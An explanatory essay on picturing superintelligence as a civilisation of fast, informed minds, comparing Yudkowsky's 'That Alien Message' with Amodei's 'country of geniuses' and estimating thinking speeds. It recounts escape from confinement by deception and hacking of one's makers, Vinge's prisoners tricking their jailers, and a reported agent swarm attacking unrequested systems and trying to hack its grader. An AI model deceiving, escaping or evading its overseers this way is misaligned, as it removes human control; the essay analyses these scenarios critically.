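# Imagining superintelligence as a civilisation of fast, well-informed minds

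## Why people imagine a civilisation instead of a superior mind

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds at very many kinds of thinking. Such an intellect is hard to picture, so people who want to reason about one often imagine a civilisation of very able minds that think much faster than humans and share everything they know. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did this in his short story "That Alien Message" (2008). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, did it again when he described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (2024).

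The definition of superintelligence has stayed much the same for decades. In a mailing-list *FAQ* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that beats the best human brains "in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He left open what it runs on and whether it has experiences. His essay *Superintelligence* (2009) widened this to "every significant cognitive domain". In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define it as a mind that far outdoes every human at "almost every sort of steering and prediction problem", where steering means choosing actions that bring about a desired result.

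A critic quoted in Irish Tech News calls this idea the largest hole in the book's logic. One common worry is that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, so "smarter" has no clear meaning. The book's online supplement, *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, responds with an example of two siblings. If each is better at one thing, nobody can say which is smarter, but if one is better at two thousand things and the other at one, it is silly to call them equally smart. This seems right, but it shows only that "smarter" can be meaningful, and leaves open whether anyone will build a superintelligence.

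The "almost" in these definitions also matters. The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players, with a rating of about 3700 against a human record of 2882. Yet *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* points out that it is easy to set up positions that people judge better than Stockfish does.

### Predicting a smarter mind

The story that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, most wanted to write was about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried a similar one, and the editor John Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, opens with this anecdote. Chess is the easiest way to see why Campbell had a point.

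In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could have played at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers were far weaker players than Kasparov, so they could not build a program that could beat him and still foresee its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this: someone who could say exactly what a much smarter mind would do would be as smart as that mind.

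People can sometimes predict what a superior mind will achieve without predicting how. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky supposes that Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player trying to predict either man's move can only guess at the best one, so the guess for any given position is the same for both. But the weak player does know that Kasparov will probably win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city cannot predict each turn but expects to reach the airport.

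Arbital imagines a chess player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to an observer's honest probabilities for Deep Blue's next move. The observer expects the same thing from both players on any single turn, but not over a whole game. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably means it has found a strong continuation that the observer missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is most likely a blunder. The observer knows that Deep Blue's moves are directed at a goal and are good at achieving it, which no list of move probabilities includes.

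This knowledge depends on the observer knowing what the smarter player wants and roughly what it can affect. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but can be sure that it will not reach out and upset the board. Outside a closed game, no rulebook lists the available moves.

Deep Blue's program is a finite set of instructions, so a person with enough paper and enough centuries could work out its next move by hand. Deep Blue's advantage over that person is speed. People dispute whether every superior mind is superior in this way, but the example suggests why those who cannot describe better thinking imagine more of the ordinary kind.

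### More thinking in place of better thinking

Predicting that a superintelligence would probably succeed, without explaining how, is of little use to someone who wants to plan. A planner would want to know how long it would take to design a vaccine or break into a bank, what equipment it would need, and where it might get stuck.

Imagining a civilisation helps a planner estimate what a superintelligence could do, because everyone has some experience of what more thinking achieves. A student may solve in a month a problem that defeated them in an afternoon, a team can investigate more than one person can, and someone who has read the relevant paper avoids a year of mistakes. The thought experiment multiplies these familiar improvements. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain, the figure in Bostrom's *FAQ*, would do about two years and nine months of thinking in one day.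 A reader can then look at what good laboratories have achieved in that time to get a rough idea of what such a mind could do.

The drawback of imagining a civilisation is that it leaves out minds that think better than humans, because each member thinks as a gifted human does. If some ideas are beyond any human mind, however long it works, they are beyond the civilisation too, and the person imagining it will not notice that they are missing.

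### From Good's machine to Bostrom's three forms

The earliest well-known discussion, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), compares the machine with one very clever person rather than a civilisation. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good also distinguished intelligence from speed, writing that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination.

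Twenty years later, Solomonoff (1985) used a whole profession as the standard of comparison. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* lays out a series of milestones for the field, including a machine with roughly human problem-solving capacity in subjects such as mathematics and science, then one with the capacity of the entire computer science community, and then one with many times that capacity. Getting from the first of these machines to the second would mostly be a matter of copying, since ten thousand duplicates of the human-level machine would come close to matching the community.

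Solomonoff put the rest into two equations. Let *c* be the size of the community, people and machines together, starting at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

In words, money buys researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper in proportion to their number. Solomonoff set *A* at about 0.173, so that a community of constant size doubles *x* every four years, as he took the real one to be doing. Combining the equations gives

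d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite after a finite time, about eleven years if *R* is 0.1. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations break down near that point, and limited his claim to growth of at least a hundredfold. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year. The model leaves out the time researchers would spend waiting for factories and experiments.

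In an afterthought, Solomonoff doubted his own practice of measuring a machine's ability by the number of people it could match. He wrote that two experts in one mind are worth more than two in the same room, because speech limits how much scientists can share with each other, while the parts of a single large machine could have full access to one another. On this view, counting people understates what one large mind could do.

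In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) explicitly distinguished more intelligence from better intelligence. He called a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast "weak superhumanity", and something beyond that "strong superhumanity". He found the strong kind hard to describe, except by asking what a sped-up dog would ever understand. He used the weak kind to argue that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge also remarked that much speculation about superintelligence relies on the weak kind, but he thought the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow. Bostrom's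 *FAQ* repeats the distinction five years later and adds that the line between weak and strong may not be clear-cut.

By 2009 Bostrom was listing the advantages of machines separately: faster components, better architectures and learning algorithms, and the ability to make copies that start life with everything their predecessors knew. He thought the qualitative advantages harder to predict than the others and possibly more important. His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, turned this into three forms:

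- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the definition in one line.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. More members improve it, and so does better organisation.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, give a similar short version.

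*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the three forms of superintelligence to ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. The forms suit different tasks. For example, a person working ten times faster can find a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom says the forms differ in "direct reach", meaning what each can do as it stands, but have the same "indirect reach", because a system of any one form could eventually build the other two.

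The imagined civilisation adds speed and numbers but keeps the quality of thought at the level of the best humans. How much this leaves out is hard to measure, but chess again offers a hint. In one hypothetical match, all the world's grandmasters together choose one move a day against AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that overtook Stockfish in 2017. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. Nobody has run the match. If the bet is sound, many experts with plenty of time still fall short of one better player. However, AlphaZero also examines positions far faster than any person can, so the match would not test quality alone.

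### Testing an intuition pump

Philosophers call stories of this sort intuition pumps, meaning thought experiments built to draw out a particular judgement. Daniel Dennett coined the term in 1980 and has never meant it as an insult to the whole class. Dennett (1996), in *Intuition Pumps*, includes Plato's cave and Hobbes's state of nature among them and says, "They're not arguments, they're stories." He thinks they are fine if people use them correctly. Times Higher Education's review of his 2013 book, *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, argues that this understates their value, since a thought experiment can also appeal to conceptual truths and to consistency.

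Dennett's first target was John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for matching symbols to symbols, and his answers satisfy Chinese speakers outside. Because the man understands nothing, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Hofstadter and Dennett (1981), in their reflections on *Minds, Brains and Programs*, treat the story as a machine with five knobs: the material, the level of detail, the physical size, the nature of the worker inside, and the worker's speed. They then discuss John Haugeland's variant, in which a tiny, extremely fast demon carries signals between the neurons of a woman whose brain chemistry has failed. Searle agrees that the woman understands, and ignores the demon.

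Haugeland's variant is a poor test because it turns all five knobs at once. Searle can say that real neurons made the difference. Hofstadter and Dennett's next step is a better test. They keep the neurons, enlarge the brain to the size of the Earth and slow the demon to a human pace. If a reader now stops believing that the woman understands, the belief depended on size and speed, which seem irrelevant to whether she understands. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* collects Dennett's later advice on the method. A judgement that flips when an apparently irrelevant detail changes probably came from that detail. Dennett also holds that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, although he allows that Galileo was right to imagine away friction.

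The imagined civilisation departs from reality by factors of thousands, so it needs this treatment more than most thought experiments. Its advantage over the Chinese room is that some of its settings correspond to things people have measured, such as the output of research teams of different sizes. *Science as Intuition Pump* (Williams and Barwich, 2025) argues that Dennett wanted intuitions to be checked against scientific findings and to change with them.

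The imagined civilisation has five features that can be varied, including speed, numbers and information. Speed is how many hours of thinking a member does in one hour of outside time. Numbers covers how many members there are and how well they divide the work. Information covers what members know at the start and how freely they share it, and a phrase like "perfectly informed" can hide large assumptions about both.

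The definition of superintelligence includes neither the power to act nor common purpose. A mind can outthink everyone and still have no hands, money or friends. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, an amateur player, puts the chance of beating Stockfish in an even game at 1 in 1.3 million, then asks how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up for the amateur to win. If Stockfish had only its king, the amateur would win easily, even though Stockfish would be just as clever. Common purpose is easier to overlook because the word "civilisation" suggests a single actor. But real civilisations contain rival firms and hostile states, and a million geniuses who disagree about what they want may get less done than a thousand who agree.

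Changing one assumption at a time will miss some effects, so some assumptions have to be changed in pairs. Great speed does little for a mind that must wait a month for each piece of news, and a mind with no time to read gains little from a vast library.

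## Two versions worked through: "That Alien Message" and the country of geniuses

Yudkowsky's story gives its imagined civilisation an enormous amount of time but very little else. Amodei's country of geniuses thinks only ten to a hundred times faster than the people around it, but it starts with far more information and can act in the outside world from the first day. Both versions include figures, so we can estimate how much thinking each civilisation does and see which assumptions each version's conclusion depends on.

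### Half a megabyte from the stars

*That Alien Message* takes place on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140, a score that about one person in 260 reaches today. Children learn calculus in sixth grade, at eleven or twelve. Potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million, so a world of eight billion such people would have eight million of them. This figure is fairly conservative, because simply raising everyone's IQ by forty points would make a one-in-a-million talent roughly one in fifty.

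In "That Alien Message", some stars in the galaxy begin to change, with one becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer every 1,005 milliseconds. The changes arrive at regular intervals only at Earth, so something seems to be aiming them here. The pattern looks like a string of binary digits, or bits, and almost everyone who can help starts working on it. A few respected thinkers warn against calling it a message, because anyone who could make stars flicker and wanted to talk could have sent a simpler signal.

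The bits come in groups of 32, and neighbouring groups are very similar. The second differs from the first in only 7 places. A sender who wanted to save space would have removed this repetition, and its presence suggests that the groups describe neighbouring parts of something. After about five hours, at bit 16,385, the sequence begins to roughly repeat itself. Since 16,384 is 32 × 512, people conclude that they are looking at a grid with 512 cells in each row.

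Each cell divides neatly into four groups of eight bits, so the obvious guess is a flat picture made for eyes with four kinds of colour receptor. But cells that are neighbours along a row are more alike, on average, than cells that are neighbours in a column, and a flat picture on an even grid should not have this property. The stars stop flickering after 256 rows. The whole grid contains

32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits,

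which is half a megabyte and takes about 49 days to arrive.

Nothing more happens for ten years, and by then two theories remain. In one, the grid shows objects in a space with five dimensions, three of one kind and two of another. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Researchers know that a complicated enough theory will fit any data it was built to fit, so they test themselves. They give only the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the data, ask them for a theory, and check how well it predicts the other 224. The students keep arriving at the same two theories and never find a better one.

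The stars then start again with a second grid. After 128 bits, or about two minutes, it is clear that the grid fits small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. A third grid follows ten years later. Two positions of an object give its velocity and three give its acceleration, so physicists have to make a major change to their equations after the third grid. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

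Here Yudkowsky interrupts the story to give its moral, that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence he had. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. The story illustrates this moral but cannot be evidence for it, because Yudkowsky chose what the grids contain. He made the objects in them obey regular laws, kept the noise in the signal low, and made the correct theory one that human mathematicians can think of.

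### The senders turn out to be slow

After receiving frames for some millennia, people can see creatures in the picture moving objects with tentacles and making signs. The creatures are trying to teach humanity to say "rock". They have badly underestimated humanity, so people infer that the creatures are not very bright. People's best guess is that the creatures' Einsteins are about as able as human undergraduates, and that the creatures built a technological civilisation by collecting data for a very long time. People also become fairly sure that their universe is a simulation running on an alien computer. They decide not to look for bugs in the simulation because they might accidentally shut themselves down.

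Another million years pass before the aliens explain how to signal back. By then most of humanity is in frozen storage, and the Earth is run by nine "supergeniuses", clones who work well together and are subject to computer safeguards. Humanity then pretends to be stupid, persuades the aliens to give it internet access, breaks into their computers, and works out their biochemistry. Finally, it tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into microscopic machines.

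From the first conversation to the end, this takes three alien days, or half a billion human years. If an alien day is as long as ours, the speed-up factor is

500,000,000 × 365.25 ÷ 3 ≈ 61 billion.

The crew thinks far faster than Vinge's prisoners, who thought a million times faster than their masters. At the crew's speed, the ten years between grids are about five thousandths of an alien second, so the aliens are sending something like high-speed video, at nearly 200 frames a second. The crew takes about a century, or a twentieth of an alien second, to solve the alien version of the protein folding problem, which is how to work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence.

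In "That Alien Message", the humans take thirty alien minutes to learn the aliens' psychology and talk them into providing internet access, and five more to understand their network. This leaves over 71 of the 72 hours for everything else, including laboratory orders and a delivery by post. The humans think 60 billion times faster than their captors, but this does not make the post any faster.

### Humans in the part of the AI

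In "That Alien Message", humans play the part of the AI. They run on someone else's computer, they can reach their makers only through a narrow channel, and their makers think of them as slow learners. Readers who doubt that a confined machine could ever get out can therefore imagine planning the escape themselves, and from the inside it seems much easier.

Nobody in the story is far above human level. The nine supergeniuses are still human, and they do the kinds of things people do, only with more time. Whenever anyone tries to build a powerful AI, the hardware melts. Yudkowsky says he included this only because he needs humans to be around, in the flesh, for seventy years. But it also means that the escape doesn't depend on Bostrom's "indirect reach", the ability of a fast mind to build a better one.

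The humans have other advantages besides speed, because the aliens are also less intelligent and never suspect anything. To see how much speed contributes, one could use Dennett's method and change those two settings. Suppose the aliens were as clever as the humans and had read a story like this one before starting the simulation. They might still lose, but they could refuse to provide internet access or pause the simulation whenever they wanted time to think. Pausing would cancel a speed-up of any size, and the aliens could do it without understanding anything the humans had said. The ending depends on the aliens' failure to pause at least as much as on the speed-up factor of 60 billion.

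The story also assumes that humanity stays united for half a billion years. Yudkowsky does offer a mechanism, since nine well-matched clones are easier to keep together than nine billion strangers. But about a hundred million people pass through the crew, and none of them decides to warn the aliens or bargain with them, though any one of them might have.

### Fifty million geniuses

Amodei developed his version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay about the good that AI could do, because he wanted to be precise about what kind of AI he meant. He calls it "powerful AI" because he finds the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) imprecise and full of hype. His definition starts with a single model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.

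The model can do whatever a person working remotely can do. It can use text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. It works on its own for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

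Once a company has trained such a model, it can use the same computers to run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, and some might have extra training for particular jobs. Amodei summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei took the speed range from the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. His figure is therefore based on measurement, unlike Yudkowsky's. But reading and writing speed is only a rough guide to thinking speed, since a system may need many more or many fewer pages than a person to reach the same answer.

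In 2024 Amodei described the country mostly as a research institute. He asked readers to imagine AI in biology as a "virtual biologist" who designs experiments and directs others to carry them out, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students, rather than as a tool for analysing data. He thought such a workforce might defeat most diseases within five to ten years, even though experiments, missing data and human institutions would all slow it down.

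In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic compared future AI to "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people" appearing on the world stage, possibly by 2026 or 2027. Amodei developed this comparison in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asked readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major state, and that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and the adviser has to decide what to worry about.

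Amodei lists five worries. The country might have hostile aims. It might follow anyone's instructions, in which case terrorists could use its people as mercenaries. A dictator or a company might control it and use it to seize power. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth among very few people. Whatever its aims, it might also change the world so quickly that the side effects are destabilising. Amodei thinks a competent adviser would call this situation perhaps the gravest national security threat in a century. Fortune (2026) opened its report on the essay with that judgement.

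Most of the items on this list describe a country with the same speed, numbers and ability but different motives, and every version gives the adviser something to fear. Amodei calls the analogy imperfect because the geniuses might be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien in their motivations". A human country of 50 million would have a familiar range of motives. An adviser could also study its families, factions and history, but would need other sources of information about an AI country.

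The inhabitants also became more able between the two essays. In 2024 they were smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In the 2026 scenario they are "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. One such mind would nearly meet the definition of a superintelligence by itself, and Amodei imagines 50 million. The word "genius" suggests Einstein, but Amodei describes minds more capable than his, so this version is less useful for working out what ordinary human thinking could achieve if there were enough of it.

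### How much thinking is that?

Multiplying the number of inhabitants by their speed gives the amount of thinking that the country gets through in a calendar year. At the two ends of Amodei's range, the answers are

50 million × 10 = 500 million person-years

50 million × 100 = 5 billion person-years.

Each inhabitant experiences between ten and a hundred years in one calendar year, so a forty-year scientific career would take between about five months and four calendar years.

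These totals count every hour of the day for both people and machines. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy running continuously can work about 8,800, so the output in human working years is more than four times as large, or about 2 to 22 billion. With only one million copies, the low end of what Amodei described in 2024, the totals would be fifty times smaller.

The January 2026 essay is not consistent about speed. Amodei repeats the range of 10 to 100 times human speed, then writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", and in the same sentence gives the country ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He does not explain the difference, though he may have meant the ten as a cautious figure that allows for time spent waiting. The difference probably matters little to the national security adviser, since 500 million person-years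 of work a year is already alarming, but it would matter a great deal to someone trying to predict when a particular discovery would arrive.

These totals don't measure how useful the thinking would be. Fifty million copies of one model might all make the same mistake, and a person-year spent waiting for a cell culture to grow counts as much as one that produces a theorem.

### From a country to a swarm

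Amodei was still using the country in June 2026, but had doubled its size. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he imagined a "virtual country of 100 million geniuses" and assigned half of them to jobs, with 10 million each in military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and general science. He compared a nation with powerful AI facing one without it to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. In this passage a government controls the geniuses, and Amodei does not discuss what they want, which was first on his list of worries in January.

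Amodei's autumn essays rely less on the picture. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI has become much better at building the next generation of AI, which has sped up progress since about the summer. The second is a real event that he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. According to Amodei, the agents behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the system grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

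In the introduction to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he sets out principles for legislation, Amodei returns to the plainer phrase "powerful AI" and drops the image of a country of geniuses. One likely reason is that he could now describe a real incident instead of asking policymakers to imagine something.

A swarm also differs from a country, whose citizens people expect to disagree and to look after themselves. If Amodei's account of the incident is right, the agents were far more united than any nation, and they did not need to be geniuses to do damage. This is some evidence that copies of an AI may share a purpose more easily than people do. But it is a single incident, and agents working on one task have fewer reasons to disagree than 50 million working on many different tasks.

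### The two versions side by side

One version needs little change to become the other. In the forum post *Dario Amodei’s “Machines of Loving Grace” sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, a reader of Amodei's essay imagines humans in a datacenter run by less intelligent beings, then asks whether the humans could take control of the world outside. This puts the workforce Amodei is hopeful about in the same position as the humans in *That Alien Message*, which had come out as an animation a month before his essay. The table lists the assumptions that differ.

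| | *That Alien Message* | Country of geniuses |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 60 billion times the aliens' | 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Number | A whole planet at first, later nine at a time | Millions (2024), 50 million (January 2026), 100 million (June 2026) |
| Ability | Human, with an average IQ of 140 | Above a Nobel laureate in most fields; in 2026, well above any |
| Information | Half a megabyte every ten years, and much later the aliens' scientific papers | Internet access from the start |
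| Unity | Almost complete for half a billion years | Copies can work separately or together |
| Motive | To get out, and to be safe from powerful, foolish makers | Left open, from obedient to alien |
| Contact with the world | None for a very long time, then a slow signal, then the internet | Everything a remote worker has, plus robots and laboratory equipment |
| Intended conclusion | A little evidence goes a long way, and a faster, smarter prisoner gets out | AI could defeat most diseases within a decade (2024); governments should treat it as a grave threat (2026) |

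The humans in Yudkowsky's story have almost no information and no way to act, but they have enough time to compensate for both. Amodei's geniuses have little extra time by comparison and rely on their numbers and access instead. A conclusion drawn from one version therefore needs further argument before it applies to the other. At 100 times human speed, half a billion years of experience would take five million calendar years, so even if the escape in Yudkowsky's story is plausible, it doesn't show what Amodei's country could do within a year.

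The two are close in total effort, though. Nine people on duty for half a billion years make 4.5 billion person-years, and Amodei's country completes 5 billion in one year at its top speed. The crew probably spent most of their time waiting for the aliens' messages. The only scientific work the story gives a duration for is protein folding, which took the crew a century. Real scientists have not needed as long. Amodei cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

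If the usual nine crew members did that century of work, it took them 900 person-years. Fifty million geniuses working at ten times human speed would do the same amount in about one minute. But if each step had to wait for the one before, extra people would not help, and the work would take the country ten years.

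## Speed: what thinking thousands of times faster would add

Work that has to be done one step at a time finishes sooner only if each step takes less time, so a civilisation needs members who think faster to speed it up. Estimates of how fast a machine could think range from about human speed to ten million times faster, depending mostly on whether they are based on transistors or on working AI systems.

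### The argument from transistors

The transistors in a computer chip can switch on and off billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Yudkowsky and Soares build an argument on this difference in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. At a billion operations a second, it could still think

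1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

times faster than a person.

The machine needs so many operations because a neuron does more than switch on and off. Yudkowsky and Soares first imagine a simple device whose transistors record which neurons are firing and whose fixed wiring determines which will fire next. It would run at transistor speed but probably miss too much, since real spikes vary in strength and timing, and fixed wiring cannot learn. So they suppose that a spike's strength changes a thousand times along its route, with each change depending on the last. They consider this a very generous assumption.

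These thousand operations cover only the signal that a spike carries. They leave out the work of determining whether the neuron fires, and nobody knows how many transistors that would take. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further steps in a row. If it needed a thousand, the speed-up factor would fall to 5,000, which is still enormous.

The argument also makes a larger assumption, that the machine has enough hardware to run every part of the imitation brain at once. It counts steps in sequence and sets no limit on the number of transistors, the electricity or the cost. This is reasonable for a claim about what physics allows, which is all that Yudkowsky and Soares intend, but we can learn little from it about the speed of existing AI systems.

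*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 blog post, estimates the thinking speed of a typical language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Producing a token takes about 200 large matrix multiplications in a row. Each needs roughly 100 microseconds to make good use of the chip, so a token takes about 20 milliseconds and the model writes about 50 a second. In the time it takes to produce one token, the chip's clock ticks about 20 million times. The post concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although one chip could work on many pieces of text at once. Even at writing, a task that suits them, they were only about twenty times faster than a quick typist.

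An engineer who works on AI chips replied that a machine with separate circuits for every connection in a model could run about a million times faster than a brain. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 system, such a machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as a leading 2024 chip. The engineer did not expect anyone to build it, because the same silicon earns more when many slower tasks share it. A 10,000-fold speedup therefore seems physically possible, but the way companies run AI today gives no reason to expect it soon.

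### A day at 10,000 times human speed

At this speed, one day of outside time gives a mind 10,000 days of thinking, or about 27 years. If someone drops a cup from a height of one metre, it hits the floor after

√(2 × 1 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.45 seconds,

which the mind experiences as 75 minutes. A sentence that takes ten seconds to say takes almost 28 hours to hear. Light needs 0.067 seconds to cover the 20,000 kilometres to the far side of the Earth, so a message there takes at least 11 minutes of the mind's time, about as long as a radio signal from Earth typically takes to reach Mars.

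Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes the passage of *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom uses the same factor. Bostrom's fast mind reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Both figures fit that factor, since a ten-hour book would take 3.6 seconds and a four-hour afternoon would allow over four and a half years of thinking. But Bostrom also says a dropped teacup would take "several hours" to reach the carpet, which is too long. The cup would have to fall from nearly six metres for the drop to last even three hours for the mind. The mind would have time to order a replacement during the fall, but next-day delivery would feel like a wait of 27 years.

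The essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* considers minds a million times faster than ours. To them, light would travel at about 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of an airliner. They could hold a normal conversation only with others in the same building, and a request to a distant website would seem to take a day or two. The essay predicts that separate groups would drift apart in language and culture, as human groups did when news travelled on foot.

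For a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, light covers 30 kilometres in each experienced second. Members of the civilisation could chat normally within one datacenter, but delays between continents would force them to communicate as if by letter. Great speed therefore makes it harder to assume that everyone shares what they know and wants the same thing. A civilisation could avoid the problem by fitting into one building, but that would limit its numbers.

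### Slow-motion video

People who warn about AI have found that when they describe a particular disaster, listeners think of a way to prevent it and then stop worrying. So some describe the difference in speed instead. They explain that transistors are about ten million times faster than brain cells, a figure that leaves out the transistor argument's allowance of 1,000 operations per spike. Then they play a slow-motion film of people on a railway platform, who hardly seem to move. Finally, they ask listeners to imagine AI systems making decisions all over the world for ten million years of their own time while one year passes for humans, who seem about as active as plants.

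One advocate tried the comparison with plants on about thirty people and thought it made all of them more thoughtful. About half also saw the film, and this half seemed to spend longer coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. This is one person's impression of friendly conversations, so it is weak evidence that the film persuades people, and it doesn't show how fast AI will be.

The film has some misleading settings, in Dennett's sense. The advocate says it is slowed about 100 times, but the camera seems to have recorded 1,300 frames a second for playback at 50, which would make the factor 26. The people on the platform are also waiting for a train, so they would hardly move at normal speed either.

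A more serious objection is that viewers naturally imagine walking around among the frozen people, but a faster mind does not come with a faster body. Flying a drone at 100 times its usual speed would take 10,000 times the kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. An AI that relies on people to do things would also have to wait for them.

Defenders reply that such an AI could talk to thousands of people at once, giving each its full attention. They add that a speed advantage far smaller than ten million times would be enough. One compares it to a war in which one side can act on only four days a year, a speed advantage of about 90 times for the other side. The comparison is convincing for contests that depend mainly on decisions, such as financial trading or propaganda, but less so for those that require moving an army. Other critics worry that the film encourages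 people to think of AI as a sped-up human mind, when AI may differ from human minds in other ways.

### More thought about fewer observations

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter analyses how speed affects a mind's decisions by treating the mind and its surroundings as two systems that each run at some speed. If both speed up equally, nothing changes between them, and the difference would show only on an outside clock. If only the mind speeds up, the effect is the same as slowing down its surroundings.

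Suppose a mind receives *n* observations an hour from its surroundings, and then starts running *k* times faster. Each hour of its thinking now brings only *n*/*k* observations, but it can spend *k*/*n* hours thinking about each one. For example, if someone who receives an email every minute ran at 10,000 times human speed, they would experience about seven days between emails. They could spend a week on each reply, but they would learn almost nothing new in the meantime.

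Hutter expects the faster mind to make better decisions in each hour of outside time, because it can reflect more on what it sees. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player who knows the perfect strategy gains nothing from more thought. Perfect play also exists in chess, but no computer can find it by brute force, so a chess player can keep benefiting from extra time. Hutter adds that extra computation helps only a mind whose methods make good use of it. Some search and planning methods keep improving until they find the best answer, while learning methods tend to level off before then in complicated situations.

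A civilisation would suffer less from the shortage of news than a single fast mind would. Hutter imagines a virtual world that speeds up together with all its inhabitants. They notice no change within it, but if they can observe the outside world, they see it slow down. Similarly, members of the imagined civilisation would still get answers, criticism and new ideas from each other at what felt like an ordinary pace, if they lived close together. Only information from outside would become scarce, which would hardly affect pure mathematicians but would leave epidemiologists with little to work on.

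A recent experiment comes close to testing Hutter's point that having a faster mind is equivalent to having slower surroundings. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 50 tasks in which the situation keeps changing, such as bidding in a live auction or steering a moving snake towards apples. In one condition, the clock kept running while the model thought. In another, the experimenters froze the task until the model had chosen its next action, which for the model is like thinking infinitely fast.

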